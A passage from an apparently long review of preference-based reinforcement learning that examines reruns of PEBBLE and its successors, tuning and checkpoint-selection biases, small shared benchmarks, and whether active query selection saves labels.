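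Failing to find the gains doesn't show that they don't exist. The printed intervals are too narrow for five runs because they use a multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples, and a variance calculated by dividing by five instead of four. Corrected intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide. On Walker-walk, the data are compatible with SURF being anywhere from 150 points worse than PEBBLE to 210 points better. Detecting a 50-point gain with this much scatter would take about 100 runs of each method.

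The budgets were also very small. An agent that walks well scores about 950 on Walker-walk, so all four methods were mostly failing, which makes them hard to rank.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), which introduced REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), also reran the family of methods. It used ten seeds and two budgets on each of five tasks. The scores are normalised returns averaged over all of training, so they depend on how fast the agent learns as well as how well it performs at the end. A score above 1 means that the agent trained on the learned reward did better than SAC trained on the true one. The last column shows the stronger of two versions of REED.

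| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
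| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

RUNE and PEBBLE have the same average, but only because of one row, Quadruped-walk at 500 labels. Without it, RUNE would average 0.39 and PEBBLE 0.44. On Sweep Into, where RUNE had seemed to halve the number of labels needed, the two methods are now within 0.01 at both budgets.

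SURF outperforms PEBBLE on all five tasks at the smaller budget, and its lead of 0.26 on Walker-walk is about five standard errors. SURF labels extra pairs itself, which should help most when the teacher provides few labels. At 500 labels on Cheetah-run, however, SURF is clearly worse than PEBBLE. Muslimani and Taylor's results at small budgets don't show the same advantage, so SURF's gain probably depends on the set-up as well as the number of labels.

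Meta-Reward-Net's average needs a correction. The table lists 0.83 for it and 0.31 for REED on Quadruped-walk with 50 labels, but a longer table in the appendix lists 0.83 for REED, with the same standard deviation of 0.12, and the paper's abstract also gives REED 0.83. If the two entries were swapped by mistake, correcting them lowers Meta-Reward-Net's average from 0.57 to 0.52, below SURF's, and raises REED's from 0.64 to 0.69. On Walker-walk with 1,000 labels, the two versions of REED also have identical means and standard deviations under all six simulated teachers, which separate training runs would almost never produce. Such errors matter when a ranking depends on differences of a few hundredths, and running more seeds can't correct them.

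In a third set of reruns, reported in *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) changed the simulated teacher so that it gave the wrong answer to up to 30% of queries. They ran every method ten times at each of five error rates and averaged the results. PEBBLE beat RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net on all six tasks. On Walker-walk, it scored 692, against 584 for RUNE, 537 for Meta-Reward-Net and 211 for SURF.

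Cheng and colleagues note that some successors matched or exceeded PEBBLE when label errors were rare, but fell behind as errors became common. They conclude that methods built to need few labels rely too much on each label being right. This would explain SURF's collapse, since a reward model trained on wrong answers will confidently repeat its mistakes when it labels the extra pairs.

With a perfect teacher and five runs, Cheng and colleagues found Meta-Reward-Net slightly ahead of PEBBLE on Walker-walk (914 against 877) and well ahead on Hammer (67% against 37%). The standard deviations on Hammer are 40 and 45 points, so even the 30-point gap is only about one standard error.

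### Rivals as replicators

All three groups reran PEBBLE and its successors to beat them with a new method, so they had much more reason to tune the new method carefully than the old ones. Metcalf and colleagues, for example, left the older methods' settings as published, even at 50 labels, which none of those methods had been designed for, but chose REED's learning rate, batch size and number of training passes separately for different tasks.

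This bias is serious when comparing the new method with the old ones, but less so when comparing RUNE with PEBBLE, because someone promoting REED gains nothing from making RUNE look worse than PEBBLE. Still, a lack of tuning doesn't affect all baselines equally. RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net each add settings to those of PEBBLE, and a method with more settings can lose more performance when nobody adjusts them to a new budget or task.

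This matters more in some reruns than in others. Cheng and colleagues used the code released with each method and, following the original instructions, tried three decay rates for RUNE on every task and kept the best. RUNE still lost to PEBBLE on all six tasks, so poor tuning of that setting can't be the explanation, although the wrong labels might be. Muslimani and Taylor used a single decay rate for RUNE throughout, but they tested two output functions for every method's reward model, kept the better one, and gave the older methods the same additional data that their own method used.

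The reruns have different weaknesses, which makes their results more informative where they agree. RUNE was not consistently ahead of PEBBLE in any of them. The results for SURF and Meta-Reward-Net depend on the task, the budget and the quality of the labels.

### The same baseline in different papers

PEBBLE appears in all of these studies, so it could serve as a common yardstick. The table below compares its scores in five cases where two groups used the same task and the same number of labels.

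| Task and labels | Source | PEBBLE's score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into, 10,000 | Liang and colleagues | 0.80 | success rate at the end |
| Sweep Into, 10,000 | Metcalf and colleagues | 0.28 | ratio to SAC, averaged over training |
| Sweep Into, 5,000 | Liang and colleagues | 0.80 | success rate at the end |
| Sweep Into, 5,000 | Metcalf and colleagues | 0.17 | ratio to SAC, averaged over training |
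| Walker-walk, 100 | Muslimani and Taylor | 174 | return at the end |
| Walker-walk, 100 | Metcalf and colleagues | 0.34 | ratio to SAC, averaged over training |
| Cheetah-run, 200 | Muslimani and Taylor | 583 | return at the end |
| Cheetah-run, 200 | Metcalf and colleagues | 0.71 | ratio to SAC, averaged over training |
| Quadruped-walk, 500 | Muslimani and Taylor | 350 | return at the end |
| Quadruped-walk, 500 | Metcalf and colleagues | 0.56 | ratio to SAC, averaged over training |

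Most of the pairs can't be compared, even though they look very different, because the groups measured different things. On Sweep Into, an agent that learns late can finish with a high success rate and still have a low average over training. On Walker-walk, 174 is about 0.18 of a good score, roughly half of Metcalf and colleagues' 0.34. Averaging could also explain part of that difference, because SAC does badly early in training too, when the ratio between the two agents can be close to 1.

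The groups also ran PEBBLE differently, and any of the differences could change the score. On the walking tasks, Muslimani and Taylor chose queries at random, while Metcalf and colleagues chose pairs on which the reward models disagreed. Muslimani and Taylor also used a reward network with four layers of 128 units instead of three layers of 256, made their queries on a different schedule, and gave PEBBLE 50,000 extra steps of random behaviour.

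The experiments that report the same measure use different label budgets. On Drawer Open, PEBBLE's final success rate is 94% with 5,000 labels in Liang and colleagues' runs and 4% with 1,000 labels in Muslimani and Taylor's. The corresponding figures for Door Unlock are 64% with 2,500 labels and 42% with 500. The drop on Drawer Open could mean that PEBBLE needs several thousand labels for that task or that it works badly in Muslimani and Taylor's set-up, and we can't tell which from the published numbers.

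Comparing a new run with a number from an older paper therefore gives much weaker evidence than comparing two new runs. SURF's sixfold saving on Window Open comes from a comparison with an older paper's number.

### Gains with stronger support

Some of the reported gains are large enough to survive this scrutiny, including those from Muslimani and Taylor's own method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP). SDP starts from recordings of poor behaviour, usually an agent acting at random, and labels every step with the lowest reward the task allows. It trains the reward model on these labels before the teacher answers any queries. It also gives the recordings to the agent, which practises for a while before the first queries so that they show something other than random movement.

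On Walker-walk with 100 labels, SDP raised PEBBLE's final score from 174 to 490 and Meta-Reward-Net's from 215 to 672. It improved the average final score in 33 of 36 comparisons across the nine tasks and four base methods. Muslimani and Taylor count 23 of the 36 as significant on either the final score or the area under the learning curve, which is also higher when learning is faster.

That count is somewhat generous because the printed p-values match one-sided tests, which detect only improvements, and a method can pass on either of two measures. With two-sided tests, the count falls to 20. Correcting for the two measures reduces it further to 16, though only about two would be expected by chance. The p-values for RUNE and SURF also seem to be swapped on two tasks. On Door Unlock, SDP raised RUNE from 26% to 36%, with a printed p-value of 0.02, and SURF from 20% to 80%, with a printed p-value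 of 0.354. Swapping them back doesn't change the totals.

The result also has a plausible explanation. Verma and Kambhampati had found, on small grids, that giving the reward model a neutral starting point reduces the influence of its random starting weights. SDP does something similar on much harder tasks. Both groups also found that setting the weights to zero works badly. SDP needs recordings of poor behaviour. When Muslimani and Taylor used recordings of a fully trained agent, the reward model learned to treat good behaviour as worthless, and the method failed. Outside researchers have yet to confirm the gains in a published rerun.

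The evidence for REED is also good, though it supports less than the paper claims. In most PbRL methods, the reward model learns only from the labelled clips. REED also trains part of that network to predict the next state from the agent's current state and action. This needs no labels, so all of the agent's experience can train the shared part of the network. The teacher's labels then only have to train a simple final layer and adjust the rest.

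REED's gain over PEBBLE is clearest in locomotion with few labels. With 50 labels, REED scored 0.62 on Walker-walk against PEBBLE's 0.21, and 0.70 on Cheetah-run against 0.35. The gap is about five standard errors on Walker-walk and four on Cheetah-run.

Metcalf and colleagues write that REED with 50 labels does as well as existing methods with 500 on three locomotion tasks, but their results support this for only one of the three.

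- On Quadruped-walk, REED with 50 labels scored 0.83 according to the appendix, well above PEBBLE's 0.56 with 500. The saving is more than tenfold.
- On Walker-walk, PEBBLE passed REED's 0.62 somewhere between 250 labels, where it scored 0.59, and 500, where it scored 0.74. That makes the saving between fivefold and tenfold.
- On Cheetah-run, PEBBLE needed 200 labels to match REED's 0.70, which is a fourfold saving.

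A fourfold saving is still valuable, but a single headline ratio hides a large difference between the three tasks, even though they all use simulated bodies from the same suite.

On the robot-arm tasks, the benefit may not come from learning to predict the next state at all. REED needs a slightly different reward network, which processes the state and action separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues tested this network without the prediction task.

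| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with the new network only | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

On the two walking tasks, the new network makes little difference and the prediction task produces nearly all of the gain. On Button Press and Sweep Into, the new network alone beats the full method, REED, in six of eight comparisons across the four budgets, ties one and loses one. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the network "does not meaningfully impact policy performance", which fits the walking tasks but not Button Press and Sweep Into. The prediction task probably helps less on those two because successive states of a slow robot arm look alike. In the other version of REED, which matches the predicted state to the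 real one directly, the network often learned to give every state the same representation, and training collapsed.

PEBBLE's advantage over Preference PPO is the oldest gain in this line of work, and we can check it against Metcalf and colleagues' ten-seed runs. The advantage is very large on the robot-arm tasks. With 10,000 labels on Button Press, PEBBLE reached a normalised return of 0.66 and Preference PPO reached 0.18. With 20,000 labels on Sweep Into, PEBBLE reached 0.53 and Preference PPO 0.16.

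The order reverses on two of the three locomotion tasks, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, where Preference PPO scored higher than PEBBLE at every label budget. With 100 labels on Walker-walk, it scored 0.68, twice PEBBLE's 0.34. Without the raw returns, these scores don't establish which method is better, because normalised returns usually compare each method with its own RL algorithm. PPO tends to learn more slowly than PEBBLE's algorithm, SAC, so Preference PPO can come close to its own baseline and still walk worse than PEBBLE.

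Raw success rates are available for Button Press, though from different papers. Liang and colleagues' Preference PPO pressed the button in 35% of attempts after 10,000 queries and in 46% after 20,000. Cheng and colleagues' PEBBLE, with a perfect teacher and apparently 10,000 queries, succeeded on every attempt in all five runs. Differences in set-up could explain part of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

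## Tuning and testing on the same few tasks

Other groups can reproduce a gain that is still limited to the tasks researchers used to develop the method. Researchers usually try several versions of a PbRL method and adjust their settings while watching scores on the same tasks they later report. This fits the method to those tasks, though it isn't cheating.

### How picking winners inflates scores

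Every method has hyperparameters, settings the designer chooses, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the network). Researchers usually choose the settings that score best on a benchmark and then report results on the same benchmark. Later papers reuse the tasks, so the field accumulates ideas that happen to suit them. Researchers rarely publish versions that lose to the baseline.

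The best score among several variants of a method tends to overstate that variant's performance, even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a researcher tests ten variants, none better than the original, and their measured scores scatter around the same true mean with standard deviation s. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls less than x standard deviations above the mean, the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. This reaches 50% when Φ(x) is 0.933, or x = 1.50, so the best score has a median about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean and an average 1.54 above it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.15 and each variant's score averages five runs, s is 0.067 and the best score overstates the variant's performance by about 0.10 on average.

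Rerunning the winning settings with new seeds removes this error. But those settings may also genuinely suit Walker-walk but work badly on other tasks, and only testing on new tasks can reveal that.

Some recent RL papers evaluate with new seeds after tuning. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses different seeds for its 200 tuning trials and its evaluation. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) chooses settings with three seeds and then runs the best settings ten more times. Tuning separately for each task is still common, as in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

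### What tuning does in ordinary deep RL

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measured how tuned settings perform on new seeds. In one experiment, automatic search tools chose settings for PPO on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height. The researchers tested these settings on ten new seeds. The scores below count the steps needed to reach the target height, so lower is better, and 500 means the agent never succeeds.

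| Search tool | Seeds used for tuning | Score during tuning | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 |
| DEHB | 10 | 156 | 465 |

Lucky seeds can explain the results for random search, because the gap shrinks with three tuning seeds and disappears with ten. DEHB, which tries many settings in shortened training runs, must have had a problem besides luck, because the settings it chose did worse on new seeds when it tuned on more seeds. With either tuner, a paper that reported tuning scores for its own method and new-seed scores for its baselines could show a large gain where none exists.

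Tuning also changes which method looks best. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, usually with about 200 combinations of settings for each pairing of algorithm and dataset. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ beat IQL with published settings but lost to it after tuning. Scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the pairings, or 83% without outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so running more seeds helps most once every method has reasonable settings.

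On robot-control tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. So a search can find good settings for a new method well before it has run enough trials to compare that method fairly with older ones. Metcalf and colleagues tuned only REED, which makes their comparison even less fair.

One remedy is to make each algorithm use the same settings on every task, as *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. Conclusions still depend on the tasks used for tuning. In 10,000 simulated experiments, they varied much more when researchers chose the settings on two of the six domains than on three.

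Games with computer-generated levels allow a more direct test of overfitting because there are always new levels to try. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on fixed sets of levels in CoinRun, a game where a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small and a large network, averaged over five seeds.

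| Training levels | Small network, familiar levels | Small network, new levels | Large network, familiar levels | Large network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

With 500 training levels, the large network leads by about 1 point on familiar levels and 10 points on new ones. Testing on familiar levels can therefore hide a real improvement as well as exaggerate a false one. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen games, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

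Randomness within a task does not reliably prevent overfitting. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents could memorise individual mazes, and that random starting positions and randomly repeated actions often failed to prevent this.

These experiments concern agents that overfit to levels, while the worry in PbRL is that researchers fit methods to tasks. It is reasonable to test an agent on walking if walking is all it has to do. But a researcher who uses a method's scores to improve it is also learning from examples, which in this case are tasks, and there are far fewer tasks available than the thousands of levels that CoinRun agents needed.

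### Tuning with the hidden reward

PbRL has an additional problem because tuning needs a score, but the method is meant for situations without one. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues write that they optimised all hyperparameters "independently for each environment". PEBBLE's learning rate was five times as high on Walker-walk as on Quadruped-walk, and the interval between rounds of questions ranged from 5,000 steps on the robot-arm tasks to 30,000 on Quadruped-walk.

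The paper doesn't state which score guided these choices. It was probably the ground-truth reward, since the only performance measures the paper defines are the true return and the success rate. If so, the tuning used information that the method is supposed to do without. Someone teaching a robot a new task through comparisons would not have that reward, so they could not tune this way. They could instead check how well the reward model predicts answers it hasn't trained on, or ask a person to compare the finished agents. Both need extra labels, and either might lead to different settings.

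Tuning and testing on the same few tasks weakens the claim that a given number of labels is enough to reach a given performance. It doesn't necessarily bias the comparison between PEBBLE and Preference PPO, because Lee and colleagues tuned both.

The hidden cost is easy to calculate:

$$\text{labels for tuning} = \text{settings tried} \times \text{seeds per setting} \times \text{feedback budget}$$

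Suppose a paper reports a budget of 1,000 labels. A modest search over three learning rates and three question intervals, with three seeds per combination, takes 27 runs and therefore 27,000 labels. If each comparison takes five seconds, the reported run needs about an hour and a half of a person's time, and the search needs another 37 hours.

RUNE seemed to halve the number of labels needed on Sweep Into, from 10,000 to 5,000. But Liang and colleagues searched over three decay rates, and repeating that search with a human teacher would take 15,000 labels, even with one run per rate. PEBBLE's settings also needed tuning at some point, but users can take them from the earlier paper without collecting more labels to tune them.

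Larger searches are common in simulation, where labels are free. For Preference PPO on the robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues chose from four settings for how often to ask questions and five for how many to ask per round. With a limit of 10,000 labels per run, trying all 20 combinations once would take up to 200,000 labels per task.

A careful user could need far fewer answers, because answers from one run can help train the reward model in the next, and methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons can reuse the whole set. If good settings carry over to new tasks, users also need to search for them only once, or not at all.

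Researchers can show how much a setting matters by publishing the results for the alternatives. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) does this for SARA, a method that rewards an agent for behaving like the preferred clips as a group. On one dataset, four versions of the reward formula scored between 83.9 and 84.7, so choosing the best gained less than a point. The reward model uses the same settings on every dataset except for training length, which varies from 2,000 to 10,000 passes through the data.

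### Reporting the best checkpoint

During training, researchers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, and test each one for a few episodes. A paper can report the score of the last checkpoint or the best one. If the last ten checkpoints are equally good, the best score among them will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true performance, on average. For example, if each of ten checkpoints has a true success rate of 60% and is tested ten times, the best observed rate will average 83%.

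The bias from reporting the best checkpoint is larger for noisier methods. Suppose two methods have the same true mean, but the standard deviation of their test scores is 0.05 for one and 0.15 for the other. Reporting the best of ten checkpoints gives the noisier method a lead of about 0.15. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) warn about this effect in *Let's Play Again* and show how noisy individual agents can be. They trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each algorithm, and had each agent play its game 100 times. One algorithm's scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level.

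Sometimes the best checkpoint really is better than the last one, but finding it by its true return again requires the ground-truth reward, which a PbRL user doesn't have.

Rajaram and colleagues use a milder rule from earlier work by Hejna and colleagues. They test the agent for ten episodes after every five passes through the training data. They average the latest eight tests, which gives a running mean over 80 episodes, and then average that over eight seeds. They report the highest point on the resulting curve. According to Rajaram and colleagues, earlier papers either give no details or take the best score from each seed and then average those scores. Averaging the best scores doesn't remove the bias, because they all err upwards.

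If the noise in each test is independent, averaging 64 tests cuts both its standard deviation and the bias to an eighth. But swings in an agent's performance can last longer than eight tests. The running mean barely reduces these slower swings, and averaging over eight seeds cuts them only to about a third. The rule also scores a method by the peak of its average curve, even if performance later declines.

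Applying the same rule to every method makes the comparison fairer, but unstable methods still benefit more. This may have put SARA at a disadvantage in some comparisons. On one of the hopping datasets with the original human labels, SARA had a standard deviation of 3, while the three methods it was compared with had standard deviations between 16 and 21.

### A small pool of shared tasks

PbRL papers draw on a small pool of tasks. The table counts those in four of the papers whose results appear above.

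| Work | Tasks | Tasks shared with another paper in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | 4 | 4 |
| Liang and colleagues (RUNE) | 7 | 4 |
| Metcalf and colleagues (REED) | 5 | 5 |
| Muslimani and Taylor (SDP) | 9 | 5 |

The 25 entries cover only 14 different tasks. Ten of these come from Meta-world, which offers 50. Elsewhere, Cheng and colleagues used six tasks, and Rajaram and colleagues used eight datasets from four environments. (Fixed datasets have a further weakness, since agents can sometimes learn good behaviour from them with the wrong reward.)

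Testing on only a few tasks limits what a study can show, no matter how many seeds it runs. If two methods are equally likely to win on a new task, one or the other will win all four B-Pref tasks 12.5% of the time. Even winning all four is therefore weak evidence that a method would win on other tasks.

The same limit affects SARA's main result. Rajaram and colleagues compared SARA with each of three rivals on six datasets at four rates of label error. For each rival, they treated the results as 24 separate comparisons in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and found p-values between 0.001 and 0.007. But the four results from one dataset are not independent. Averaging them to give one difference per dataset leaves SARA's average lead unchanged at 5 to 15 points but raises the p-values to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.06.

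To measure how often a small benchmark gives a different winner from a large one, Omi and colleagues drew random subsets from 57 robot-control datasets and ranked ten algorithms on each subset. The winner differed from the overall winner in 25% of subsets with ten datasets, 15% of those with 20 and about 10% of those with 25. They also searched 8,000 random subsets and, for each of three algorithms, found a benchmark of ten to 12 datasets on which it won clearly.

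B-Pref has four tasks, fewer than the smallest of those subsets, though the percentages may not apply to PbRL. PEBBLE and its successors share most of their code, so they may succeed and fail on the same tasks. Their scores are also close, so a change of tasks can more easily change their ranking.

There is still a good case for shared tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that without consistent evaluation, the effects of design choices are hard to understand or compare across papers. PEBBLE's published scores support this, since many can't be compared even on the same task. If every paper chose its own tasks, researchers could also favour those that suit their method. A fixed set prevents this, but it can't show whether a method works on other tasks.

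Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP on five tasks that also appear in the other three papers and four that don't. SDP's gains across these nine tasks are better evidence of a general improvement than similar gains on B-Pref alone would be.

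## Does choosing which questions to ask save labels?

Many PbRL methods try to save labels through active query selection. The software searches for pairs of clips whose labels should improve the reward model most, instead of showing the teacher random pairs.

Claims that choosing questions saves labels are easier to test cleanly than most claims of feedback efficiency. PEBBLE and Preference PPO differ in several ways at once, but researchers can test a selection rule by replacing it with a random draw and leaving everything else unchanged. Random selection is then an exact null baseline, the same method without the one ingredient under test. It needs no tuning and takes almost no effort to run.

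### How the software picks a question

The software usually draws a large batch of candidate pairs at random, scores each pair and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the teacher. Suppose an ensemble of three reward models evaluates two candidate pairs. The table shows each model's estimate of the probability that the teacher will prefer the first clip in each pair.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
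|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Pair Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is. For a probability p, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy ranges from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when it is a coin toss. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for pair X and 0.95 bits for pair Y, so selecting by highest entropy picks pair X.

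Disagreement measures how much the models' predictions differ, usually as their variance. It is 0 for pair X and 0.14 for pair Y, so a disagreement rule selects pair Y for labeling.

Information gain starts from the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual models:

$$IG = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here M is the number of models. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which model was right. Pair X scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because all three models give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, so neither answer would favour one model over another. Pair Y scores 0.95 − 0.47 = 0.48 bits. If the three models start out equally probable and the teacher prefers the second clip, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Model 3 is right from 33% to 82%.

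Disagreement between models and information gain can rank questions differently. Two models that predict 1% and 21% are as far apart as two that predict 40% and 60%, but the information gain is about three times as large for the first pair.

Coverage selects questions without using the reward models. The software treats each candidate pair as a point whose coordinates are the agent's states in both clips, and picks points so that no candidate lies far from a chosen one. This avoids near-duplicate questions, but it can use labels on varied behaviour that has little to do with the task.

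### Random questions in simulated robotics

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared selecting questions by disagreement with selecting them at random, keeping the rest of their system the same. The results suggested that selecting by disagreement made the agent worse on some tasks. They described their rule as a crude approximation, but most later methods kept it.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared six selection rules on Quadruped-walk, using the same method, PEBBLE, for all of them. They tested budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries, with ten runs for each rule. Disagreement and entropy beat random selection, but coverage did not, and it also slowed selection.

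Another experiment used a simulated teacher that calls two clips equal when their true rewards are close. Choosing questions by disagreement or entropy drew more "equal" answers than the other rules did, but still led to better walking. An "equal" answer is useful because it trains the reward models to give both clips the same total reward, which corrects them if they had predicted a clear winner.

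This comparison has more runs than most, but it covers only one task. Lee and colleagues also used disagreement to choose questions in all their main experiments. If they tuned PEBBLE that way, its settings may suit disagreement better than random selection.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

PEBBLE draws its questions from the agent's past experience. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why choosing questions carefully often gains so little. The reward models' predictions tend to disagree about unusual behaviour, much of which the agent no longer produces. A label on such a clip may improve the reward model overall without helping the agent with its current behaviour, a problem the paper calls query-policy misalignment.

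In one example, an agent had to cross a flat square as quickly as possible, with only eight labels to learn from. Random selection and selection by disagreement both chose mostly clips of places that the current policy rarely visited. When the questions came only from recent behaviour, the agent learned much faster.

A second test covered walking and running with a two-legged body, and running with the Cheetah body. At each round of questions, Hu and colleagues calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the chosen clips. The likelihood was low for the clips selected by PEBBLE's method. Restricting the questions to recent behaviour raised both the likelihood and the agent's score. The higher likelihood only confirms that recent clips resemble recent behaviour, but the better scores support the argument.

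Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, keeps a small pool of the latest trajectories, usually ten, and picks clips from it at random. It therefore replaces disagreement-based selection with random selection from a different set of candidates. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store of trajectories instead.

They support the idea with an error bound. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by ε on average in the situations the agent visits, and the agent's estimate of future reward adds an error of α. The agent's estimate of how good its current policy is then has an average error of at most

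$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where γ, typically 0.99, is the factor by which the agent discounts reward for each step of delay. With that value, reward errors count a hundredfold, but only those in situations the agent visits. The bound concerns how well the agent judges its current policy. To improve, the agent must also judge actions it rarely takes, and the bound doesn't cover those. A pool of recent clips could therefore be too narrow. Hu and colleagues note that clips from a very small pool tend to look alike, which makes the questions less informative.

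In the main results, QPA scored higher than PEBBLE on all nine tasks, with five runs of each method. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, QPA scored 803 and PEBBLE scored 389, a gap of about four standard errors. On the three robot-arm tasks, QPA led by only five to seven percentage points, with standard deviations of up to 43 points. QPA also did better than PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 100 labels from two people.

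However, these scores reflect all of QPA, which also draws half of the agent's training data from recent trajectories and cuts 20 shorter pairs out of every labelled pair. The experiments that change only the questions give better evidence about selection, but even they don't fully separate the effect of the pool of clips from the effect of the selection rule. That would take four versions, combining old or recent clips with selection at random or by disagreement.

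Hu and colleagues' results are compatible with those in *B-Pref*. Selecting clips by disagreement can beat random selection from a large store of old clips, and random selection from a small store of recent clips can beat both.

### A better reward model can matter more than better questions

Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested active selection on a larger scale in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, using 12 datasets of recorded behaviour covering locomotion, mazes and a robot hand. For each dataset, the software could choose from 150,000 pairs of clips. A simulated teacher answered eight starting questions and then 60 more, with mistakes on roughly 5–15% of pairs.

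Information gain requires a range of plausible reward models, and the paper compares five ways to produce that range. The first is the usual ensemble. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network. The Laplace method and last-layer MCMC estimate which other network weights would fit the answers. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, tracks a probability distribution over 200 combinations of weights and updates it after every answer.

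Zhou and Biyik ran each method with active and random questions, using 12 seeds. The score is the log-likelihood of the teacher's answers on 3,000 test pairs, averaged over the learning process and rescaled. It rises when the reward model gives higher probabilities to the teacher's actual answers.

| Method | Gain from active questions | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
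| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active questions clearly helped three of the five methods. They did not clearly help PreferenceEKF, the method the paper proposes for active learning, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that its active version performs on par with its random one. In one passage they write that, with information gain, the active version did better than the random one for all five methods, but in their own test the active version of dropout did slightly worse.

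The paper's largest gains come from the reward model. With active questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, and switching it to random questions lowered its score by only 0.01. PreferenceEKF with random questions therefore still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active questions. Someone who compared only the two active versions could easily attribute the lead to better questions.

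The rule for choosing questions also mattered. PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC did no better than with random questions when they used disagreement or entropy instead of information gain. Disagreement made PreferenceEKF much worse on two of the 12 datasets.

Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with answers from crowd workers on the same 12 tasks, and no active version beat its random counterpart. They suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. The experiment is a weak test of selection because none of the reward models predicted these answers well, and choosing the questions makes little difference if a model can't learn much from any of the labels.

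They also trained agents on the rewards learned from the simulated labels, and the agents all reached similar scores despite the differences in the table.

### Near-ties in language model data

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes a rule designed for comparisons. Common rules from statistical experimental design choose the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, which Zhao and Jun point out can waste labels. Such a rule would choose a pair with an estimated difference of 3 ± 2 over one with 0.2 ± 1, even though the better answer is almost certain in the first pair and still in doubt in the second.

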